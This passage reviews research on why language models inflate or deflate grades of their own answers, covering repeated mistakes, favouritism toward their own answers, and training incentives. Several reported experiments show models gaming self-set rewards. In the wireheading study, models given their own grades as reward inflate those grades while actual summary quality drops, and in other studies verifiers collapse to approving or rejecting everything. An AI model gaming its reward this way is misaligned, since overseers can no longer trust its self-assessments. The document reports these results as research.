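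A model could give lower grades to answers under its own name because of the name's reputation, not because it takes the answers to be its own. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them. The name's reputation could explain why Gemini appeared to be harsh on itself.

Some models may still learn to be modest when they grade themselves, since people often play down their own work and developers train assistants to admit mistakes. This is conjecture. The harsher essay ratings could fit it, but other evidence is against it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted that they would behave less harmfully than a generic AI agent, but also that they would be more capable, which a modest model would probably play down. These were predictions, not grades, and the researchers added the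 comparison after seeing the data.

A modest model should also become more confident in an answer when the answer is moved from the assistant's turn to the user's. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' 72 comparisons, average confidence fell every time. None of those models was known to reject most of its own answers, so a modest model could still exist. But Chae and colleagues' quality scores fell by no more than about 0.2 points on seven- or ten-point scales, far too little to make a model reject nearly everything it writes. The larger falls in the essay test concerned harm rather than quality.

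## The view that the grader repeats its first mistake

Someone who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" in a quiz and then mark it correct when checking the paper. A language model may grade its own answers too highly for the same reason. The knowledge and reasoning that led it to a wrong answer also make that answer look right when the model grades it. On this view, a model can inflate its grades without being lenient in general or preferring its own work.

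This account fits facts recalled from memory well. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one because the checker only has to look for repeated digits, but checking the year of a battle from memory has no such shortcut. A model that could recall the correct year while grading would probably have given it in its original answer.

### A grader that solves the problem again

As a simplified illustration, suppose the grader solves each problem again from scratch, in the same way as before, and passes the first answer only if the two match. If the attempts are independent, an answer's chance of passing equals the model's chance of producing it. A wrong answer that the model gives 90% of the time will then pass 90% of the time, and a right answer that it gives 30% of the time will fail 70% of the time. Real models may grade differently.

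This grader inflates stable mistakes and deflates unstable successes. Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer *a* to a particular question. The model gives *a* and then passes it with probability p(a)², so the pass rate for the question is the sum of these squares over all possible answers:

signed bias = Σ p(a)² − p(right answer)

Five invented questions show how much the bias can vary.

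| What the model answers | Accuracy | Pass rate | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the right answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Right 70% of the time, one wrong answer 30% | 70% | 58% | −12 |
| Right 30% of the time, seven wrong answers 10% each | 30% | 16% | −14 |
| Right 10% of the time, one wrong answer 90% | 10% | 82% | +72 |
| Always the same wrong answer | 0% | 100% | +100 |

On a test with equal numbers of all five kinds of question, the model would be right 42% of the time and pass 71% of its answers, which is inflation of 29 points. Without the last two kinds, it would show deflation of about 9 points. Stable mistakes create across-run bias, but whether they add up to across-question bias depends on which questions the test contains.

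Solving the question again can't make a model fail all its answers, because a right answer that it always gives will always pass. More generally, the pass rate can't be lower than the square of the accuracy, whether for one question or a whole test. A model that is right 60% of the time must pass at least 36% of its answers. The largest possible deflation is 25 percentage points, for a model that is right half the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. A pass rate of 1% would require an accuracy of 10% or less, so a model that fails nearly all its answers while getting many of them right must have some other problem.

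This limit assumes that the grader solves problems in the same way as the solver. If a model reasons at length to find an answer but has to grade it immediately, its second answer may reliably differ from the first, and it could then fail the same right answers every time. The limit also assumes that the grader can recognise equivalent answers. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a grader that required an exact match would fail nearly all of them. Both problems are failures to repeat the first attempt, so neither fits the view that the grader repeats it too closely.

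### How often models repeat a wrong answer

Models often repeat the same wrong answer on some hard tests. One 2026 study drew 50 answers per question from several models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The most consistent model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its results. The repeated answer was wrong in 48% of those results.

Together, these figures mean that about 37% of that model's results were stable mistakes. A grader that solved the problem again would pass each of these mistakes at least 80% of the time. Agreement still correlated with correctness (0.20 to 0.59 across the study's comparisons), so such a grader would have some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The study did not ask the models to grade their answers, so it shows that the stable mistakes needed for this kind of inflation exist, but not that real graders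 work by solving the problem again.

### Rejecting implausible answers

If a model passes its mistakes because they still look right to it, it should be stricter with mistakes that look wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). The model first answered 7,227 trivia questions with random sampling turned off and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each question again, with its own response labeled "Your answer", and had it output only "Y" or "N" for whether the answer was correct.

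Gemma passed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which implies inflation of about 15 points. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, passed 95% and 50%, which implies inflation of about 18 points.

For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers also had GPT-4o write three false answers, or foils. The hard foil was plausible, the easy foil was on topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated foil came from a different subject. After grading each answer, Gemma gave its own version of the correct answer.

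| Answer shown to Gemma | Wrong answers passed | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 | – |
| Hard foil | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 | 75% |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 | 93% |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 | 99% |

Gemma rejected nearly every unrelated foil, so a simple preference for "yes" can't explain these results. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the lean towards "yes" reflects how hard the answer is to evaluate.

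The change in the criterion, c, is weaker evidence than it looks. c is measured from a midpoint that moves down when the wrong answers become less plausible, so a grader with a fixed, lax standard would show much the same drift. Gemma passed at least 97% of right answers in every condition, so its threshold may have hardly moved. The results therefore also fit a general grading habit, provided that the grader can tell plausible answers from implausible ones.

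The prompt also labelled the foils differently, as "The candidate's answer", so ownership may explain part of the gap between Gemma's own mistakes and the hard foils. It can't explain the fall from 31% to 2%, because all three kinds of foil had the same label.

A bigger difference is that Gemma's own mistakes come only from questions it got wrong, while the foils covered all 1,929 questions, most of which it had answered correctly. It's much easier to reject a wrong answer when you know the right one. Gemma's new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time when it replaced a foil, but only about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own mistakes in the main test. This supports the idea that a model misses its own errors largely because it doesn't know enough to correct them.

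Gemma also underrated itself on part of another task, in which it judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the 3,395 cases that the study classes as neutral, Gemma was right 59% of the time but passed only 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. Overall, it passed about 46% of its answers, a deflation of 13 points.

Gemma passed nearly all its answers in the other cases, so it didn't deflate its grades across the whole task. A grader that solves the problem again would behave like this if its neutral answers were unstable, and 13 points is within the limit of 24 for a model with that accuracy. But Kumaran and colleagues didn't report how often Gemma would repeat those answers.

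### Similar models miss the same errors

If shared knowledge is the problem, a model should also miss errors made by other models that solve problems the way it does. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers on nine sets of problems, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and general knowledge. The main analysis used 21 models trained to follow instructions. Each verifier reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The prompt always described the answer as a student's, so no model was told that it was grading its own work.

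Models that were better at solving problems passed more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

To measure similarity directly, the researchers used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They compared the solutions of 12 models and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This held within and between model families. The result was the same when they measured similarity by the probability that the verifier assigned to the solver's text.

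This is good evidence that similar models are poor at checking each other's answers, but it doesn't show why. Two models can write alike without making the same mistakes, and a verifier might accept an answer because its style is familiar. The similarity test also excluded models grading their own answers, so it supports the repeated-mistake view of self-grading only indirectly.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much a verifier would improve a system that keeps generating answers until one passes. They call this verifier gain:

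verifier gain = share of passed answers that are right − solver's accuracy

If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, about 74% of the passed answers are right, a gain of 14 points. If the verifier passed only 20% of wrong answers, the gain would be 28 points. A verifier that passes everything has a gain of zero. The measure reflects little of any deflation, since a system that can keep trying loses no accuracy when the verifier rejects a right answer.

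Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different family and smallest when a model checked itself. Some of that gap arises because a solver that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker and have more room to improve. The higher acceptance of similar wrong answers is therefore better evidence of shared mistakes than the gap in gains.

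The strongest models in the study gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, perhaps because they had already checked them while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked a solution, it has missed any remaining error at least once. But counting phrases is a crude measure, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

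### Little special knowledge of one's own errors

A model might still have an advantage in grading itself if it could detect its own uncertainty. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for this advantage in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. The questions came from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark used in the ownership experiments.

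When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did. Qwen also knew more, scoring 83.5% on MMLU to Llama's 78.3%, so knowing the subject helped more than having written the answer.

In another test, the models saw only the question and predicted whether the answer would be right. Llama scored 77.6% and Qwen 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that neither model has private knowledge of its own correctness. But always predicting "right" would have scored about as well, because the models answer most MMLU questions correctly. The scores may be similar only because neither model had learned much about which questions are hard.

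Without this training, Llama was a poor judge of its own answers. Its P(True) verdicts were correct 79.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 20.0 points and an AUROC of only 0.584. A grader that passed every answer with complete certainty would have almost the same accuracy and calibration error. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reached an AUROC of 0.849 on Llama's answers after training on records of eight models' right and wrong answers. The questions and answers therefore contained clues to Llama's mistakes that Llama's own grades didn't reflect. The comparison doesn't show that outsiders are better judges, because Llama had no such training.

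### Stronger models and their remaining mistakes

Better solvers may also stick more firmly to the mistakes they still make. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer. They compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could declare a tie.

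When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% on MMLU. Weaker models generally did this less often, though the trend was less clear on programming problems than on those two tests.

Yet on mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. A grader that solves the problem again and picks the matching answer would produce both results. It would usually choose its own answer because that answer was usually right, and it would also choose its own answer when it repeated a mistake.

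Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain tend to be on harder problems, where the wrong answer may be especially plausible. The trend therefore doesn't show that stronger models are more biased in general. A fair test would compare strong and weak models' mistakes on equally hard problems. The same limitation affects Lu and colleagues' finding that better solvers pass more of their own wrong answers. Chen and colleagues used pairs, so their percentages are not pass rates.

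### What a second look can add

The main objection to this view is that models often detect mistakes they have just made. For example, GPT-5 sorted its own patches almost perfectly in the baseline of Khullar and colleagues' coding experiment. Reading a finished patch can reveal a problem that was hard to foresee while writing it.

Gemma's verdicts also differ from those of a grader that just solves the problem again. With random sampling turned off, such a grader would reproduce its first answer, so it would pass all its own answers and reject every foil that differed from them. Gemma instead rejected about a third of its own mistakes and passed 31% of the hard foils.

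Gemma also did not mainly pass the mistakes it had been most likely to write. Among its wrong answers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted which ones would pass about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.48 in one analysis and 0.53 in another. The confidence Gemma had stated when it first answered was a better predictor, at 0.70 to 0.74. This is evidence against the simple model, although token probabilities also depend on an answer's wording and so are an imperfect measure of how often Gemma would give the same answer again.

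Kumaran and colleagues liken answering to recall and grading to recognition. A person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. They found that Gemma's internal state at the line break just after the answer predicted whether it would catch a mistake, with an AUROC of at least 0.89. The instruction to check the answer comes later in the prompt, so it can't have affected that state. The evaluation therefore seems to begin as soon as the model has read the answer, and it draws on information that the original token probabilities don't contain.

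How much this second look helps seems to depend on the kind of mistake. In Phalod's tests, the probabilities that Qwen-7B used to choose its answers to science questions barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.555. P(True) raised this to 0.886, but on questions about common misconceptions it raised the AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, P(True) did worse than the original probabilities on the misconception questions, with an AUROC of 0.494 compared with 0.614.

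A model may repeat a popular misconception when it grades its own answer, because it has probably read that misconception many times. Phalod suggests that a model may notice weak reasoning but miss a false statement that reads fluently, though it stresses that the experiment doesn't demonstrate this. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

Reasoning before the verdict can also help. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step than when they answered immediately, and that models trained to reason at length chose them least often. The relative improvement was larger for mathematics and programming than for MMLU, perhaps because more reasoning can expose a slip in a calculation but can't supply a missing fact. Reasoning first doesn't make self-grading reliable, however. The verifiers in the study by Lu and colleagues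 also reasoned before each verdict, and the strongest still gained almost nothing from checking their own work.

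## The view that training sets the direction

A model may also pass or fail most of its answers because that verdict scored highest during training. Reinforcement learning has a model produce many outputs, scores each with a number called a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This strengthens any behavior that scores well, even if the developers wanted something else.

This view explains both inflation and deflation with one mechanism. It also has experimental support that the other views lack, because researchers can choose the reward and observe which way the grader's judgements shift. In several experiments, graders drifted towards passing everything or failing everything, usually in the direction expected from the reward.

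### Why giving one verdict pays

If a model's own pass-or-fail grades are its reward, its average reward is the share of its answers that it passes. That share is highest when it passes every answer, however bad.

Developers can instead reward verdicts that match the answer key. For a model with accuracy *a*, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the average reward is *a*H + (1 − *a*)(1 − F). A perfect grader gets the highest reward, but a grader that ignores the answers can come close. If only 10% of answers are right, a grader that marks every answer as wrong matches the key 90% of the time.

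| Grader | Grade is the reward, 10% right | Reward for matching the key, 10% right | Reward for matching the key, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Fails everything | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Some skill (H 70%, F 20%) | 25% | 79% | 71% |
| Perfect | 10% | 100% | 100% |

When 10% of answers are right, the grader with some skill gets less reward than the one that fails everything. To get more, its H must be over nine times its F, or over (1 − *a*)/*a* times in general. If H is 70%, F must be below 8%. A grader below this ratio can therefore gain reward by rejecting more answers, even though this makes it less useful.

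When 90% of the answers in training are right, the easy solution for a grader is to pass everything. A reward for accurate verdicts can therefore push a grader toward inflation or deflation, depending on how often the training answers are right.

### When the self-grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model sets its own reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. They first prove that, under simple assumptions, wireheading earns more reward than honest work. If a perfect self-grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, each honest step earns at least 1 − r less than a perfect self-grade would. Later rewards can't make up the difference, because the model could have given itself perfect grades at those steps too.

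They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, called "Honest", the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external score. A control condition used the external score as the reward, with no self-grading.

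When the grade was the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while their external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. In the Honest condition, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries but close to zero or negative on the other two tasks.

The figures for summaries need care because the external score was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference. A good summary in different words can score well below 1, so part of the 0.55 may come from comparing different scales. The gap of 0.37 between the two conditions is more informative because both used the same external score. Even so, if Honest summaries were about as good as the control ones, around 0.15 of that gap would come from worse summaries and the rest from higher grades.

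Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks. The smaller inflation on film reviews could also be a ceiling effect, if the models labelled about 80% of the reviews correctly. A model can inflate its grades and still do the task. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, because the reward neither penalized nor encouraged good answers.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a more realistic system at the AI company Cohere. The system turns each request into a checklist. A request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel" becomes a list of three items, and a response that meets two of them earns partial credit. One model, Command R7B, both wrote the responses and judged every item.

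Training without safeguards lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps, even as the reward the model gave itself improved. Dash and colleagues call the underlying failure "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves almost every item whatever the response contains. They describe the drop as "consistent with" collapse, but it is indirect evidence because IFEval measures the quality of the responses, not the verdicts.

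They give two causes. The first is correlated priors, meaning that the responses a model is most likely to write are also the ones it's most likely to approve by mistake, as in the repeated-mistake view. The second is that the writer and the verifier share parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An update can therefore raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the verifier more lenient, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

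Another of their experiments helps separate these causes by using a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier. The verifier started with the same blind spots as the writer, but training couldn't make it more lenient. After 200 steps, the writer scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. Blind spots may therefore explain why the model didn't improve, and shared parameters why it got worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the frozen run was half as long.

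### When most answers are wrong

*RL Tango* (2025) reports the opposite collapse. It trains a solver and a verifier together on mathematics problems, and rewards the verifier when its verdict matches the answer key. Most of the solver's early solutions were wrong, and with the standard training method, the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect. The paper describes this as a trivial but locally stable strategy. The solver and verifier were separate models, so this wasn't strictly self-grading, but the same incentive would apply to a model that grades itself.

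A baseline in *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to self-grading because one model played both roles. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved a problem, judged its solution, and revised it if the verdict was "wrong". Training used no answer key. Instead, the model's most frequent answer counted as correct, and the verifier was rewarded for agreeing with that label.

The verifier came to reject nearly every answer, whether correct or wrong. Since every rejection triggered a revision, the model discarded its correct answers too. Its final accuracy dropped from around 45% to almost zero, and then its first attempts also broke down.

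The calculation for a model that is right 10% of the time doesn't fully explain this collapse. At 45% accuracy, marking every answer wrong would match a true answer key only 55% of the time. Pan and colleagues instead argue that the verifier learned far more about what wrong solutions look like, because wrong solutions differ widely while those that reach the most common answer tend to use similar reasoning. They didn't test this explanation separately from the other parts of their remedy.

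Training on majority votes also makes a model's mistakes more stable. When Pan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with ordinary majority voting, its outputs became more uniform, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. A grader that checks answers by solving each problem again would repeat more of these mistakes and mark them correct. Training can therefore cause inflation even if it never rewards a high self-grade.

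### Making constant verdicts less profitable

*RL Tango* prevents its collapse by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution. Each solution's weight is proportional to one over the square root of the size of its class, so with 10 right and 90 wrong solutions, a right one counts three times as much as a wrong one. A grader that fails everything then gets 90 of 120 points, or 75% of the credit, instead of the 90% it would get without weighting. Another grader beats that score if its H is more than three times its F, rather than the nine times needed without weighting.

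In practice, the weights apply to advantages, not directly to rewards. An advantage is how far a reward lies above or below its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has one right and nine wrong solutions, and the verifier calls all ten wrong. The mistaken verdict has an advantage of −3, and each of the nine correct verdicts has an advantage of +1/3. These add up to zero, so if the verifier can't tell the solutions apart, training does not discourage the verdict "wrong" overall. If the right solution has three times the weight of each wrong one, the total is negative, and training discourages calling every solution wrong.

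When right and wrong answers are equal in number, a grader gains nothing by always giving the same verdict. Any grader that ignores the answers scores 50% on average, and a grader can score higher only by raising H above F. Pan and colleagues balance the two in their method, CoVerRL. For each problem, the verifier judges up to eight solutions that reach the most common answer, and it judges a solution with the least common answer the same number of times.

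CoVerRL didn't collapse, but it also replaced the baseline's reinforcement learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from balancing. In a small Qwen model, the verifier became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones but was still biased toward accepting answers. The share of wrong answers it filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of the correct ones. One likely reason it still passed so many wrong answers is that the labels come from majority votes, so a mistake that the model makes consistently counts as a correct answer in training.

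The right balance can also change during training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three Qwen2.5 models only for judging their own mathematics answers correctly. They note that a model's answers are often mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. They therefore rebalanced every batch, because a correction that suits the start of training could push the model's judgments the wrong way by the end. *RL Tango* handles the same problem by updating its weights during training.

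The smallest of the three models improved its accuracy at grading another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%. The same model trained only to solve problems reached 46.0%, so better solving alone didn't improve its grading. These accuracies don't show whether the remaining errors were too lenient or too harsh.

To stabilise their system, Dash and colleagues trained the verifier on examples with known labels, which gave it a standard other than its own judgments. They also replayed recent responses, using the model's verdicts as labels when its repeated votes were clear enough. Finally, they added a penalty for approving items in responses that had failed at least one requirement. The table compares the versions.

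| Version | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Grades itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy as verifier | 200 | 73.8% |
| Labelled examples, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, weak penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Replayed responses added | 100 | 76.3% |
| Eight votes per item instead of three | 100 | 77.0% |
| Larger outside model as verifier (GPT-OSS-20B) | 200 | 82.4% |

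If the penalty is too strong, the verifier can withhold approval from good work as well. The replayed responses have a weakness similar to that of majority voting, because an item that the model wrongly approves in at least 75% of its votes becomes a positive example. The labelled examples are the main protection against this. All the stabilised runs ended after 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would keep working for the 400 steps that the collapsed run lasted.

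### Rewarding accurate self-reports

If rewards can create a bias, they should also be able to reduce one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answers. This tests whether training can make a model's claims match its accuracy, though it isn't self-grading because the model doesn't see its answer.

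A model earned one point for a right answer and one point for a self-report that matched its performance. Without the point for right answers, a model could earn every self-report point by answering everything wrongly and truthfully reporting that it knew nothing. Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of standard reinforcement learning. This method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy, and shifts the model towards the copies that score higher.

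The table compares the share of questions that each model answered correctly with the share it claimed to know. The difference is a signed bias in the model's self-reports, not in its grades.

| Model | Right before | Claimed before | Bias before (points) | Right after | Claimed after | Bias after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 53.8% | +11 | 41.9% | 37.9% | −4 |
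| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 18.2% | −17 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 36.2% | −14 | 60.7% | 67.6% | +7 |
| Gemma3 4B | 46.5% | 19.1% | −27 | 55.6% | 53.3% | −2 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 53.7% | 14.6% | −39 | 55.6% | 58.1% | +2 |

The average size of the bias fell from about 22 points to 3. The models also got better at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Before training, Llama marked about 17% of the questions it got right as known, and 12% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 73% and 39%, and its d′ had risen from 0.20 to 0.89. The reward therefore changed both Llama's threshold and its discrimination.

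These conditions were favourable, since the models answered roughly half of the questions correctly and giving the same self-report every time scored poorly. The lower bias may not carry over to other material. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events, then gave it the same trivia training and tested it on the fictional facts. Its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the share of self-reports that matched its performance fell from 53.9% to 49.0%.

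The model got 51.1% of those questions right. At that accuracy, a model with a positive d′ can have a match rate as low as 49.0% only if it claims to know the answers to at most about 3% of the questions. A d′ calculated from so few "yes" responses is fragile. If the published figures all come from the same run, the model underrated itself by about 48 points on the fictional facts, despite a bias of only −4 on trivia. A reward for accurate self-reports can thus fix the bias on one set of questions and leave a severe bias on another.

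### From training experiments to released models

Some released models overestimate what they know, and others underestimate it. On Park and colleagues' trivia questions, GPT-5.2 claimed to know 92.6% of the answers and got 85.2% right, while Gemini 3 Flash claimed 96.3% and got 92.7% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed 82.2% but got 93.2% right, a deflation of 11 points. Differences in training could explain this, but so could differences in how the models interpret the question. Developers rarely publish the rewards they use, and without those details, a proponent of the training view can explain any result after the fact by assuming a reward that would have produced it.

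One pressure on released models comes from public benchmarks, many of which reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so a model never scores higher by abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

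Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns whether a model answers at all, not how it grades its answer. A model could guess because these benchmarks reward guessing, and then correctly grade its guess as probably wrong. The benchmarks therefore explain why models give so many doubtful answers better than they explain why models grade those answers as correct. Training that never rewards doubt might also make models less willing to express it when they grade themselves, but this is conjecture. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning increased calibration error, which fits the idea, although such tuning changes much else.

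Some inflation also appears without any reward for high grades, as in the Honest condition of Africa and Ting's experiment. That condition isn't a neutral baseline, though, because the training updates still covered the text of the grade. They could therefore make some grades more likely than others, even though the reward ignored the grade.

One suggested cause of deflation is training a model to criticise itself. Developers sometimes have a model critique its drafts and then train it on the improved versions. If training rewarded critiques for finding faults, and didn't penalise false alarms equally, the model could learn to find fault with good answers too. The collapse to "wrong" in *RL Tango* shows that rewards can lead a model to reject every answer, but the cause there was a shortage of right answers, not critique training. It is therefore still conjecture that critique training makes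 released models harsh on themselves. GPT-5.1's low self-grades in the merchant-risk study don't need this explanation, because they matched the experts' scores.

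## Tests and corrections that separate the explanations

The four explanations often account for the same result, but they predict different results when a researcher changes one part of the grading and keeps the rest the same.

| What changes | General habit | Favouring its own | Repeated mistake | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent author (same text, new label) | No change | Higher grade under the "own" label | No change | Changes only if training rewarded it |
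| True author (no label, equal quality) | No change | Own answers score higher if the model recognises them | Own mistakes pass more often, and so do similar models' | Changes only if training rewarded it |
| Difficulty | Similar pass rate throughout, so more inflation on hard questions | Own answers keep their advantage at every level | Most inflation where the model repeats its mistakes | Lean depends on how many answers were right in training |
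| Verdict wording ("Is it wrong?") | A preference for "yes" reverses the bias, a lax standard doesn't | Own answers keep their advantage | No change | Reverses if training rewarded a particular word |
| Stage of training | No prediction | Begins once the model learns which turns are its own | Grows if mistakes become more stable | Direction follows the reward |

The training view makes the least specific predictions because a reward could produce any of the patterns that the other three views predict. It can also be true alongside any of them, since it explains where a bias came from and they explain what happens during grading.

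Some of these predictions already have good tests. The chat-template experiment showed that the apparent author of an answer affects its grade, and the collapsed verifiers showed that rewards can determine the direction of the bias. Researchers still disagree about how much of the error is specific to a model's own work, and whether hard questions make models appear to favor their own answers.

### Subtracting severity and quality

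A model's average grade for its own work depends on how good the work is, how leniently the model grades everyone, and how much extra it gives itself. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) isolated the last factor in *COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION* by having eleven open models grade one another. The models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answered 300 questions about images under various conditions. Every model then graded all 158,400 conversations, including its own, producing 1.74 million verdicts.

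The results form a grid with one row per judge and one column per answering model. Each cell holds the share of that model's answers that the judge marked correct. For each cell, Sai Teja and colleagues calculated:

residual = score − judge's mean − answering model's mean + grand mean

The judge's mean score reflects its severity, and the answering model's mean score reflects the quality of its work. Subtracting both from the score a judge gives its own answers removes the overall level of the scores twice, so adding the grand mean puts it back once. Suppose a judge passes 60% of all answers, the judges together pass 50% of that judge's answers, and the grand mean is 55%. With no favouritism, the judge should pass 60 + 50 − 55 = 55% of its own answers. If it passes 62%, the residual is 7 percentage points.

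The most lenient judge passed 72.0% of all answers and the most severe passed 40.4%, a range of about 32 points. All eleven models favored their own answers, but by a much smaller average of 2.6 points, ranging from 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average is about 1.6. The method slightly understates this bonus because each model's grade for itself counts towards both means. If all eleven gave themselves the same bonus, the method would measure 10/11 of it, so a measured 2.6 points would correspond to an actual bonus of about 2.9.

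Qwen2.5-VL-3B's bonus was the largest, but it may reflect compression rather than favouritism. Compression makes a judge overrate all weak work, and this model was the weakest in the study. The judges' average scores for the models ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%, so a judge that gave every model the same score would show a residual of roughly 15 points for the weakest one, even if it couldn't tell which model wrote each answer. Compression can't explain the strongest models' bonuses, though, because it would make them negative.

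These judges also saw the correct answer to each question, so this wasn't strictly self-grading. The answer key should have made judges less likely to repeat their own mistakes, so the result is better evidence about leniency and favouritism than about shared errors. Surprisingly, the judges still differed by 32 points. All eleven agreed on only 27.8% of a sample of 400 conversations.

### Models that mark themselves down

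Self-specific bias inflated scores in all eleven results, but other studies have found models for which it appears to be negative, including several from Meta's Llama family.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to measure quality, rather than the average of other models' scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts and rated all the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three people also rated each answer. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

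rating = judge's severity + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + noise

The self-bias term applies only when a judge rates its own answer, and the family term only when it rates an answer by a sibling model. The slope allows for judges whose scores change too little or too much with quality. If two answers have the same human score, the self-bias term is the extra score the judge gives its own.

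Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mostly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small. The researchers compare them to a gap of 0.02 between two models, on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.0.

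Noise in the human scores could have produced part of this pattern. The raters' agreement beyond chance was low (an average alpha of 0.28), partly because nearly all the answers got high scores. If the human scores are noisy, the regression gives them too little weight, and some of the real difference in quality ends up in the self-bias term. A strong model would then seem to favour itself and a weak one to mark itself down. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the better models, and Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest.

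This artefact does not explain Llama's low faithfulness scores well, because the human raters saw hardly any difference between the models on faithfulness. Llama may have scored itself too low, or it may have detected faults that the raters missed. The raters' agreement on faithfulness was especially low, with an alpha of 0.15.

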